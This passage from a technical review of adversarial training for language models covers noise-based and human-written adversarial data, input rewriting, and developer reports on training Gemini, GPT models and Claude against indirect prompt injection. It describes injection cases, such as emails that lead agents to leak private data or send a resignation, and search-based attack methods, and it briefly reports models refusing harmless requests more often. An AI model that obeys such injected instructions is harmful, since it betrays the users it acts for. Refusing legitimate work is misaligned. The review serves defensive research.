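where a is a random number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.7, mixing a positive review with a negative one gives a training example whose target is 70% positive. The method can mix originals, adversarial copies or one of each. The table gives accuracy on IMDB under regenerated attacks, for the version that mixes one summary vector per text.

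| Training | BERT, PWWS | BERT, TextFooler | RoBERTa, PWWS | RoBERTa, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 24.2 | 1.6 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Originals and adversarial copies | 25.8 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 12.5 |
| Originals, with mixing | 32.0 | 2.7 | 41.4 | 22.3 |
| Originals and adversarial copies, with mixing | 60.9 | 17.4 | 55.1 | 49.2 |

Mixing made the adversarial copies far more useful, as the coverage explanation predicts. But mixing the originals alone beat adding adversarial copies in three of the four columns, even though a blend of two unrelated reviews does not cover any particular synonym swap. Mixing may help by making the model's confidence change more gradually between examples. It could also weaken the attacks without making the model much more robust, because PWWS and TextFooler use the model's confidence to decide which words to change.

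Adding more copies did not necessarily make models more robust. Si and colleagues found this when they varied the share of training examples they attacked from 25% to 100% on SST-2 and from 5% to 20% on IMDB, and *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* reports the same for A2T. Neither result counts strongly against the coverage explanation, since even one copy of every training example covers a tiny part of the space. But they do suggest that adding modestly more similar copies is a poor way to improve coverage. The reading experiments and the mixed perturbations in the code study suggest that adding different kinds of copies may work better.

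Making new adversarial copies during training can reduce robustness. When Si and colleagues regenerated the copies before every pass through SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy was 28.8% under PWWS and 7.7% under TextFooler, compared with 41.9% and 16.8% when they made all the copies once. They suspect that the early copies were too easy because they came from a model that had barely begun fine-tuning. A2T and the procedure of Howe and colleagues avoid this by training on clean data first.

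Weak testing explains another part of the pattern. A model that does well on a fixed test but badly when the same attack is run again may never have had much protection to transfer. This accounts for most of the gap between the fixed and regenerated results for A2T. It can't account for the results of Howe and colleagues, whose models resisted fresh and stronger runs of the attack they had trained on but failed when the hostile text was moved to the start.

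Even regenerated attacks can be too weak a test. PSO fooled the undefended BERT on 81.6% of short film reviews but only 43.8% of IMDB reviews, although TextFooler succeeded on 85% or more of both. PSO tries many combinations of words, so it may often have run out of its 5,000 queries on long reviews. Part of the drop in its IMDB success rate to 16.5% after A2T training might therefore disappear if the attack were allowed more queries.

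GAIRAT, a 2021 training method for image classifiers, gives more weight to images that an attack can easily get the model to misclassify, much as MMEL gives more weight to high-loss copies. It appeared to make classifiers more robust than ordinary adversarial training did, but the gains shrank when researchers tested it with stronger attacks. The weights depend on how easily the training attack succeeds on each image, so a model can improve on the heavily weighted images under that attack without becoming equally robust to other attacks. High-loss selection of text could have the same weakness, because the ranking depends on the attack that made the copies. A developer can check for this by training one model on high-loss copies and another on random copies, then testing both with a stronger attack that draws its edits from a different source.

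## Tests on human-written attacks and naturally varied text

Training on machine-made perturbations can help a model handle text that people write, depending on how closely the perturbations resemble those people make. Training translation models on random typos of suitable kinds makes them better at handling real misspellings. Training on word swaps found by a search gives some protection against attacks that use similar searches, but can make a model worse at handling statements that people wrote to fool it.

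### Real and random spelling mistakes

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and from essays by language learners. They used these to replace every word in transcripts of TED talks for which they had a recorded error, about 40% of the words in French and German. They then trained translation models that read each word letter by letter, using either clean or altered transcripts. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

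| Training text | German, clean | German, real errors | French, clean | French, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 14.0 | 42.5 | 17.4 |
| Two letters swapped in each word | 32.7 | 13.4 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
| One keyboard typo in each word | 32.9 | 13.9 | 38.5 | 16.9 |
| Scrambled words or keyboard typos | 32.0 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 18.7 |
| Real errors | 25.8 | 34.6 | 28.8 | 36.0 |

Training on synthetic errors barely helped with real ones. Training on real errors worked far better, though it lowered scores on clean text by 9 to 14 points. The comparison was also unfair, because the training and test text used real errors from the same recorded list. The German list covers only 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, so the model could learn many of the misspellings individually.

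Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a much better result from synthetic errors on the same translation task. They left 60% of words unchanged and made one random edit to each of the others, with equal chances of deleting, inserting, substituting or swapping letters. With as many real errors as possible in the test text, the German score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, the French from 11.5 to 19.4 and the Czech from 16.6 to 18.9. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

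Belinkov and Bisk altered nearly every word and made one noisy training set for each kind of error. Karpukhin and colleagues altered fewer words, made new errors for every pass through the data, and used a newer type of network. They attribute their success mainly to deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk didn't include, and tested this by removing one kind of edit at a time.

| Training errors | German score with real errors |
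|---|---|
| All four kinds | 23.3 |
| Without swaps | 23.1 |
| Without substitutions | 20.2 |
| Without insertions | 18.8 |
| Without deletions | 15.0 |

Without deletions, most of the gain disappears. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deleting or inserting a letter changes the distances between the other letters, so the network has to learn to handle letters in unexpected places. A simpler explanation is that people often leave letters out. When Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 real German errors, 32% were omissions and 34% came from the way words sound. Some of the sound-based errors also drop a letter, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". The smaller amount of noise and the new errors in every pass may have helped too, but neither study tested them separately.

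Training a model on other kinds of edits can make it worse at handling misspellings. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 500 statements with altered numbers, and its accuracy on misspelled statements fell from 57.3% to 47.3%.

Training on synthetic errors helps translation most when the text contains many errors. With about 10% of German words misspelled, it raised the score from 27.9 to 31.3, but with 2.4% misspelled, it raised the score only from 32.7 to 33.0. On Reddit posts with no added errors, the score rose by half a point for French to English and fell by half a point for English to French. These posts differ from the training text mainly in having new words, slang, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which random typos don't imitate. Misspellings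 aren't especially common in them.

Karpukhin and colleagues got a large gain on ordinary misspellings just by choosing suitable kinds of edit, without searching for harmful errors or ranking them by loss. Nobody has shown that selecting the highest-loss versions would add to that gain.

### Imitating people who attack a model

People who try to fool a model often write a new sentence, which is a much larger change than a typo. Adversarial NLI is a dataset of such attacks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Over three rounds, workers wrote hypotheses that fooled a model, and researchers trained stronger models on the results for workers to attack in the next round.

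In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) used the first round to generate more attacks and tested whether these helped against the two later rounds. They compared two generators, both based on Google's T5 language model.

Direct imitation trains T5 to write the hypothesis that a person wrote, given the premise and the desired label. The second method, ICE, adds a small classifier that estimates from T5's internal vectors whether the text so far fits the desired label. Before each token, ICE adjusts T5 to make that label more likely. ICE tends to recombine pieces of human attacks. For example, it combined a hypothesis about Nassau County's population with another about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had increased.

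The researchers took a BERT classifier already trained on the human-written attacks from the first round and trained it further on generated attacks. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would score about 33%.

| Additional training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler's word swaps | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack's word swaps | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
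| ICE, imitating ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE, imitating human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Imitating human attacks raised accuracy on both later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Word swaps lowered it on the first two rounds and raised it slightly on the third, where the original classifier did worse than guessing. ICE gave much smaller gains on the later rounds when it imitated ordinary examples, so most of its benefit came from the human attacks. The best classifier still got more than half of the later attacks wrong.

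These results raise a doubt about high-loss selection. Among copies with correct labels, those made by TextFooler fooled the classifier 98% of the time, compared with 87% for direct imitation and 88% for ICE. Pooling all three kinds and keeping the copies that the classifier got wrong most often would therefore have favored TextFooler's, even though they were the least useful for training.

Wrong labels don't explain the difference either. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 copies of each kind and found correct labels on 51% of TextFooler's, 78% of ICE's and only 39% of those from direct imitation. Yet direct imitation improved accuracy on all three rounds, which they call surprising and can't explain.

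The method needs many human-written attacks to imitate. When the generator learned from only 100, the classifier's accuracy on both later rounds was lower than with no generated attacks. When it learned from 1,024, accuracy was 36.5% on round 2 and 36.1% on round 3. The classifier in these tests had still trained on all 16,900 attacks from the first round, so the results don't show that collecting only a thousand would be enough.

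Results for detecting hate speech were weaker. The measure was the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a harmless one. ICE raised it from 0.76 to 0.83 on attacks from the round it imitated, but by only 0.02 on each of two later rounds, which is about one standard error.

For both tasks, the later rounds were a fixed test set of attacks that workers had written against other models. Nobody asked people to attack the improved classifiers. The additional training also lowered accuracy on ordinary inference questions.

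### Questions written to fool a model

Developers can also pay people to write the hard examples. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. The researchers randomly assigned them either to write ordinary questions or to try to fool a BERT or ELECTRA model, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question the model got wrong.

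The experiment repeats the comparison of hard and random copies, using human-written questions. Workers wrote five adversarial questions per passage, trying to fool the model. For each passage, the researchers put the adversarial questions that had fooled the model in one training set, the same number of randomly chosen adversarial questions in a second, and the same number of ordinary questions in a third.

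The next table shows their average scores for a RoBERTa model, using the questions aimed at BERT. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers on three test sets that other researchers had collected adversarially and on twelve from a wide range of sources.

| Training questions | Three adversarial sets | Twelve other sets |
|---|---|---|
| 23,100 existing questions | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| With 11,300 ordinary questions added | 28.7 | 47.7 |
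| With 11,300 random adversarial questions added | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| With 11,300 questions that fooled BERT added | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Both kinds of adversarial question raised scores on the adversarial sets by about ten points. On the other sets, adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's scores. On all twelve sets, random adversarial questions worked better than those that had fooled BERT. Since these scores are averages over ten training runs, the pattern is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seed.

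The questions that fooled BERT were also an unbalanced sample. In validation sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial questions and 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so selecting its failures removed most questions about them. Ming and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they selected only hard records to train a guardrail. Wrong answers may have added to the problem, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

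This is some of the most direct evidence against keeping only the examples a model gets wrong. But these questions were chosen by whether BERT got them wrong, a cruder criterion than ranking by loss, and were usually used to train a different model. Kamalloo and colleagues selected copies for the model they were training, had a teacher relabel them, and got gains on questions from other sources.

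### Twenty rounds of human attack

Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions in one round, against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds on a small task in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). Workers wrote hypotheses about ten paragraphs, and the model had to decide whether each hypothesis followed from its paragraph. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round.

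The test consisted of about 980 hypotheses that experts wrote about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. Training on ordinary writing gave the best results for the first four rounds, but its benefit soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated model reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary writing, so the latter's accuracy was about 79%. People reached 93.2%.

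The attacks on the updated model were more varied than the ordinary hypotheses, used more complex sentences, and had fewer accidental clues, such as wording that gives away the label even without the paragraph. Each attack cost about twice as much to write and check, but Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacks were still better value because additional ordinary hypotheses soon stopped helping.

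This seems to contradict the study of question answering, where training on successful attacks made models worse on most ordinary tests. Updating the model explains only part of the difference, because training on attacks against the unchanged model also beat training on ordinary writing after 20 rounds. The choice of training data probably matters more. Wallace and colleagues kept every hypothesis whose label other workers had confirmed, whether or not it had fooled the model. Their training data are therefore more like the random adversarial questions, which did little harm, than the questions that had fooled BERT.

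Wallace and colleagues also collected about 700 examples for each paragraph and tested on the same paragraphs, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had at most five questions per passage and tested on other sources. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, MNLI and HANS, all three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy as the original model. Neither study found that human attacks made a model generally better on text from other sources. Together, the studies suggest that a developer should collect attacks over many rounds, check every label and keep the failed attempts.

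### Noisy instructions

Users of chat models often type their instructions carelessly, so researchers have tried fine-tuning on damaged instructions. Bai, Li and colleagues, in *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, tested six kinds of noise, including shuffling, cutting and replacing words. One replacement turns "give the correct answer" into "give the forty answer". They also perturb the embeddings, and the training loss for each example is

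L(noisy instruction) + λ L(noisy instruction + δ)

where L is the loss on the correct answer, δ is a vector perturbation that raises the loss, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The starting size of δ is smaller when the noisy instructions differ more from the originals, so that the two kinds of noise together don't overwhelm the model.

With random replacement, all three models scored higher on all eight datasets, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. The datasets are standard tests of tasks such as finding names in text and classifying news. The gains suggest that noise can help models learn a task, but they don't measure how well the models handle badly typed instructions from real users.

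In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on about 123,000 examples and varied the share with damaged instructions from none to all. The damage included misspelling, deleting or shuffling a quarter of the words. They then tested the models on both clean and damaged instructions.

Most effects on the smaller models were slight. When all the test instructions were damaged, training on only damaged instructions raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, from 68.9% to 69.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 60.7% to 61.2%. Scores on undamaged instructions hardly changed.

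The largest gain on damaged test instructions was Qwen's on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Qwen scored 54.9% before fine-tuning, 50.6% after training on clean instructions, and 54.8% after training with half the instructions damaged. Training on damaged instructions therefore prevented the loss that clean fine-tuning caused, but did not make the model more robust than it was at the start. Llama scored 56.5% after clean training and 56.7% after training with half the instructions damaged.

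The scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are hard to interpret. Qwen trained on clean instructions scored 12.6% when a quarter of the test was damaged and 44.6% when all of it was, which suggests a problem with the scoring.

Both studies corrupt instructions at random or by simple rules, and neither compares high-loss versions of an instruction with random ones. Their results are also a poor guide to how models perform with real users, because people who type carelessly rarely put a quarter of their words in the wrong order.

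### Rewriting the input instead

A developer can also correct the input instead of changing the model. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google's spell-checker, accepting its first suggestion for every error before sending the text to Google Translate. The score on misspelled text rose from 18.6 to 25.0 for German and from 16.7 to 21.4 for French, still far below the scores of 38.7 and 43.3 on clean text. For Czech it fell from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because the spell-checker often had to choose among many forms of the same word.

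In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) showed 16 examples of a classifier's training text to a language model with 7 billion parameters and asked it to rewrite each new input in the same style. The classifier labels the original and four rewrites, and the final label comes from averaging its probabilities or taking a vote. The method needs no access to the classifier's weights.

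The researchers tested classifiers for sentiment, toxic comments and news topics on text from unfamiliar sources. Their method raised average accuracy across the three tasks by 4.5 points for BERT and 2.7 for T5, but lowered it by 0.7 for Falcon, a larger language model. For BERT, back-translation raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while randomly inserting or replacing words slightly reduced it. BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar sentiment data rose from 52.1% to only 57.2%.

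Rewriting adds computation to every query, whereas retraining takes it once. To reduce this, the researchers rewrote only inputs on which the classifier was unsure, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σ p ln p

With two labels, the entropy H is 0.06 when the classifier is 99% confident and 0.67 when it is 60% confident. For sentiment, rewriting the least certain 57% of inputs kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained. But this shortcut is a poor defence against an attacker. The BERT classifier was almost certain that "Spotless performance by the actor" was negative, so its entropy would be near zero and the program would not rewrite that review.

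Sometimes it's better to use the rewriting model for the task itself. On unfamiliar toxic comments, it reached 71.8% on its own, while BERT with rewritten inputs reached 61.1%. On sentiment, it did worse than BERT, at 50.6% against 57.2%. Today's much stronger language models would probably produce better rewrites, but they would also be more likely to outperform the classifier on the task itself.

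In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) directly compared rewriting instructions with retraining the model. They attacked the instructions for three classification tasks with typos and with word swaps from TextFooler. In one defence, the model itself repairs the instruction before following it, and can repeat the repair up to five times. In another, LoRA fine-tuning brings the model's internal vectors for a damaged instruction closer to those for the original. A third fine-tunes the model to repair instructions. The table gives the share of its accuracy the model lost under attack.

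| Defence | Typos | Word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Fine-tuning on internal vectors | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Repeated repair, no fine-tuning | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Repeated repair, with fine-tuning | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Repairing the input without any training removed most of the damage from typos and did better than both fine-tuned defences. Word swaps are harder to undo because the altered instruction can still be a plausible sentence, and fine-tuning the model to make repairs helped most against them. Some of the training examples came from PromptBench, which also supplied the test instructions, and this may have favoured the fine-tuned methods. For typos, a developer would do well to try repairing the input before generating and ranking perturbed copies for retraining.

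## What developers report about deployed models

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all train their models to resist hostile text. Google and OpenAI generate much of that text automatically and favour the attacks that work. The main target of all three companies is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. If a user asks for a summary of new emails, one email might contain instructions to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. All three companies report low or falling attack success rates, but none has published a comparison between training on successful attacks and training on random ones.

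### Success as a yes-or-no score

Keeping only successful attacks is high-loss selection in which an attack scores 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can work once and fail the next time. If an attack works with probability q, the model's loss on ignoring it is −ln(1 − q), the same formula as for Gupta and colleagues' harmful rate. This loss is 2.3 when q is 0.9 and 0.11 when q is 0.1. Suppose a developer has 500 attacks of each kind and tries each one once. About 450 of the attacks with q = 0.9 will work, and about 50 of those with q = 0.1, so the high-loss kind makes up 90% of the training set instead of 50%. Trying each attack many times, as Gupta and colleagues did with each jailbreak, would give a finer score. Chen and colleagues' detector of prompt injections also relied on a yes-or-no score.

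The fullest account of this step is Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5. Researchers wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, then generated many thousands of injected instructions that the model obeyed. They ran the model again on each one with a warning in its prompt, and kept only responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They trained the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying a target answer.

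OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company keeps training new versions of the agent built into Atlas, its web browser, against its best automated attacker. It gives priority to attacks on which the agent currently fails. In one such attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a hostile email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

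*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained alongside a group of defenders. The attacker earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train a later model, GPT-5.6. The researchers measured each attack's average success over several trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

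GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each held-out set, including this stronger half, and 89% in the best case. A model can therefore learn something about strong attacks from weaker ones. But the researchers did not train another version on the stronger half or on a random half, so the result doesn't show which half is better to train on. The weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks may also be hard by ordinary standards.

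Anthropic trains Claude to resist prompt injections by placing them in simulated web content and rewarding the model when it recognises them and refuses to comply. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which covers Claude Opus 4.5, does not explain how the company chose the training attacks.

Selecting attacks that were graded as successful can also select the grader's errors, much as ranking by loss selects mislabelled copies. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, the model's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. A model trained on many such attacks might learn to refuse to write in Chinese. The researchers used programs and language models to reject invalid attacks, but acknowledge that some wrong or ambiguous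 grades remain in their tests.

Successful attacks may also be too similar to one another. When the researchers trained an attacker against a single defender, it often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses produced more variety.

### Attack success before and after training

Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 separately, generating new attacks for each model. They tried to make the model send a user's passport number to the attacker, either by email or through a calendar event. Only the email tool appeared in the training data. The TAP and Actor Critic attacks search for persuasive wording, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of random tokens. The table gives attack success without any outside defences.

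| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Average attack success fell from 89% to 42%. The drop was about 47 percentage points for each tool, so the protection carried over to a tool that was not in the training data. It carried over less well between kinds of attack, as Beam Search almost stopped working but TAP still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the calendar tool. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the success rate of the best attack matters more than the average.

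The researchers also tested both models on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, a much larger improvement than in the regenerated test. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on the fixed test alone. Published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

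Newer models do much better, although the tests differ. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and on 3.77% of its indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions from the developer or from OpenAI. OpenAI continued this training for the next model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded even less often.

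The table also includes results from Gray Swan, an outside security firm, and figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus models from The Decoder.

| Earlier and later model | Test | Attack success, earlier | Attack success, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, average per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
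| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |

Attack success fell by a factor of about 18 for GPT-Red and about three on Gray Swan's test. The two tests count success differently, but a larger drop for GPT-Red, the attacker used in training, also fits the earlier transfer results. Gray Swan's attacks on the OpenAI models came from a curated set of 1,810 collected in competitions during the first half of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's release, so the test was fixed, though it came from an outside source.

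Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red afresh against each OpenAI model in an environment not used for training. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection written by people, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. The human-written attacks were an easier test. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, reports that people succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in only 13% of the scenarios, compared with 84% for GPT-Red.

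Even when GPT-Red generates new attacks for a test, it might miss weaknesses in GPT-5.6 that a new attacker trained directly against that model would find. GPT-Red can query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but it finished training before GPT-5.6 began learning from it. In the researchers' controlled experiments, attackers that kept training found new strategies after the defender had learned to resist the old ones.

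OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks partly with attackers that had not supplied any training data. One of these attackers wrote half the prompts in a fixed test, and others adapted to the model's replies over several turns. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, but OpenAI points out that the fixed test exaggerates the improvement because its prompts were designed to defeat earlier GPT models.

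### How many attempts the attacker gets

A low success rate per attempt can still leave a serious risk when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.6%, this gives about 8.6% for 15 attempts, close to GPT-6 Astra's result on Gray Swan's test. So a rate of 0.6% per attempt and a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts can describe the same level of robustness.

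Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success within 20 attempts would be 98%, but the measured rate after 200 was only 78.6%. In some scenarios all 200 attempts probably failed, while in others one succeeded early. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards.

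Anthropic reports much better results for browser agents, with an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 against an attacker that adapted to the model and had 100 attempts in each environment. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about 2.3%, since a model with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 129. However, an attacker would look for the scenarios where the model is weakest rather than choose them at random.

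### Effects on ordinary work

The companies report that adversarial training does little harm to ordinary performance, but they publish few figures that isolate its effect. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. The score, 1392, matched those of other leading models at the time. They give no score for the same model without adversarial training, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

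OpenAI states that training on GPT-Red's attacks did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests, but its summary gives no figures. A harmful request often calls for a refusal, but a prompt injection arrives in the middle of a legitimate task that the model should still finish. During GPT-Red's training, defenders were rewarded for finishing the task as well as ignoring the injection. This suggests a way to avoid over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would earn less reward.

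Results for whole models are mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but refuses more harmless requests in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent. These comparisons reflect all the changes between two models, so they can't show whether training on prompt injections caused the gain or the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic don't report any effect on ordinary performance in their accounts of Atlas and Claude's browser agent, and OpenAI doesn't give attack success rates for Atlas either.

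### Several defences change at once

Developers' reports are good evidence that adversarial training is practical for very large models in everyday use. They also show how those models perform against recent attacks, which academic studies of small classifiers can't do. But comparing one released model with the next doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, let alone from selecting successful attacks.

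Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides its adversarial training. It was more capable, and Shi and colleagues suspect this made it easier to manipulate with persuasive wording, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's. The earlier table could therefore understate the benefit of adversarial training.

They also tested adding a warning after the untrusted material in the prompt, telling the model not to reveal private information. The figures are success rates for TAP with the calendar tool.

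| Model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning lowered attack success by almost 90 points on either model, while switching models lowered it by about 5 points. If a finished product combined both changes, comparing attack success before and after them would make the training look far more effective than it was on its own. However, the warning could stop a user from deliberately sharing private information with someone they trust.

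Deployed products combine several defences. Google (2025) supplements Gemini's adversarial training with classifiers that look for malicious instructions, removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. OpenAI strengthened other safeguards in the same update that introduced the newly trained Atlas agent. Anthropic improved its classifiers between the first version of its browser extension and the one it tested with Opus 4.5. Gray Swan tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards switched on.

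Wallace and colleagues ran the most useful controlled comparison, training a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker. The first had fixed weights, the second also had fixed weights but could try its attacks on the defender and revise them, and the third kept learning as the defender improved. Training against the third produced the most robust model. Like Shang and colleagues' experiment with updating an archive of attack strategies, this shows that generating better attacks helps, but not that choosing among finished ones does.

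A company that has already built the attacker should need little additional computation to compare training a defender on successful attacks with training it on random ones from the same pool. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, but both versions of the defender could train on attacks GPT-Red had already produced.
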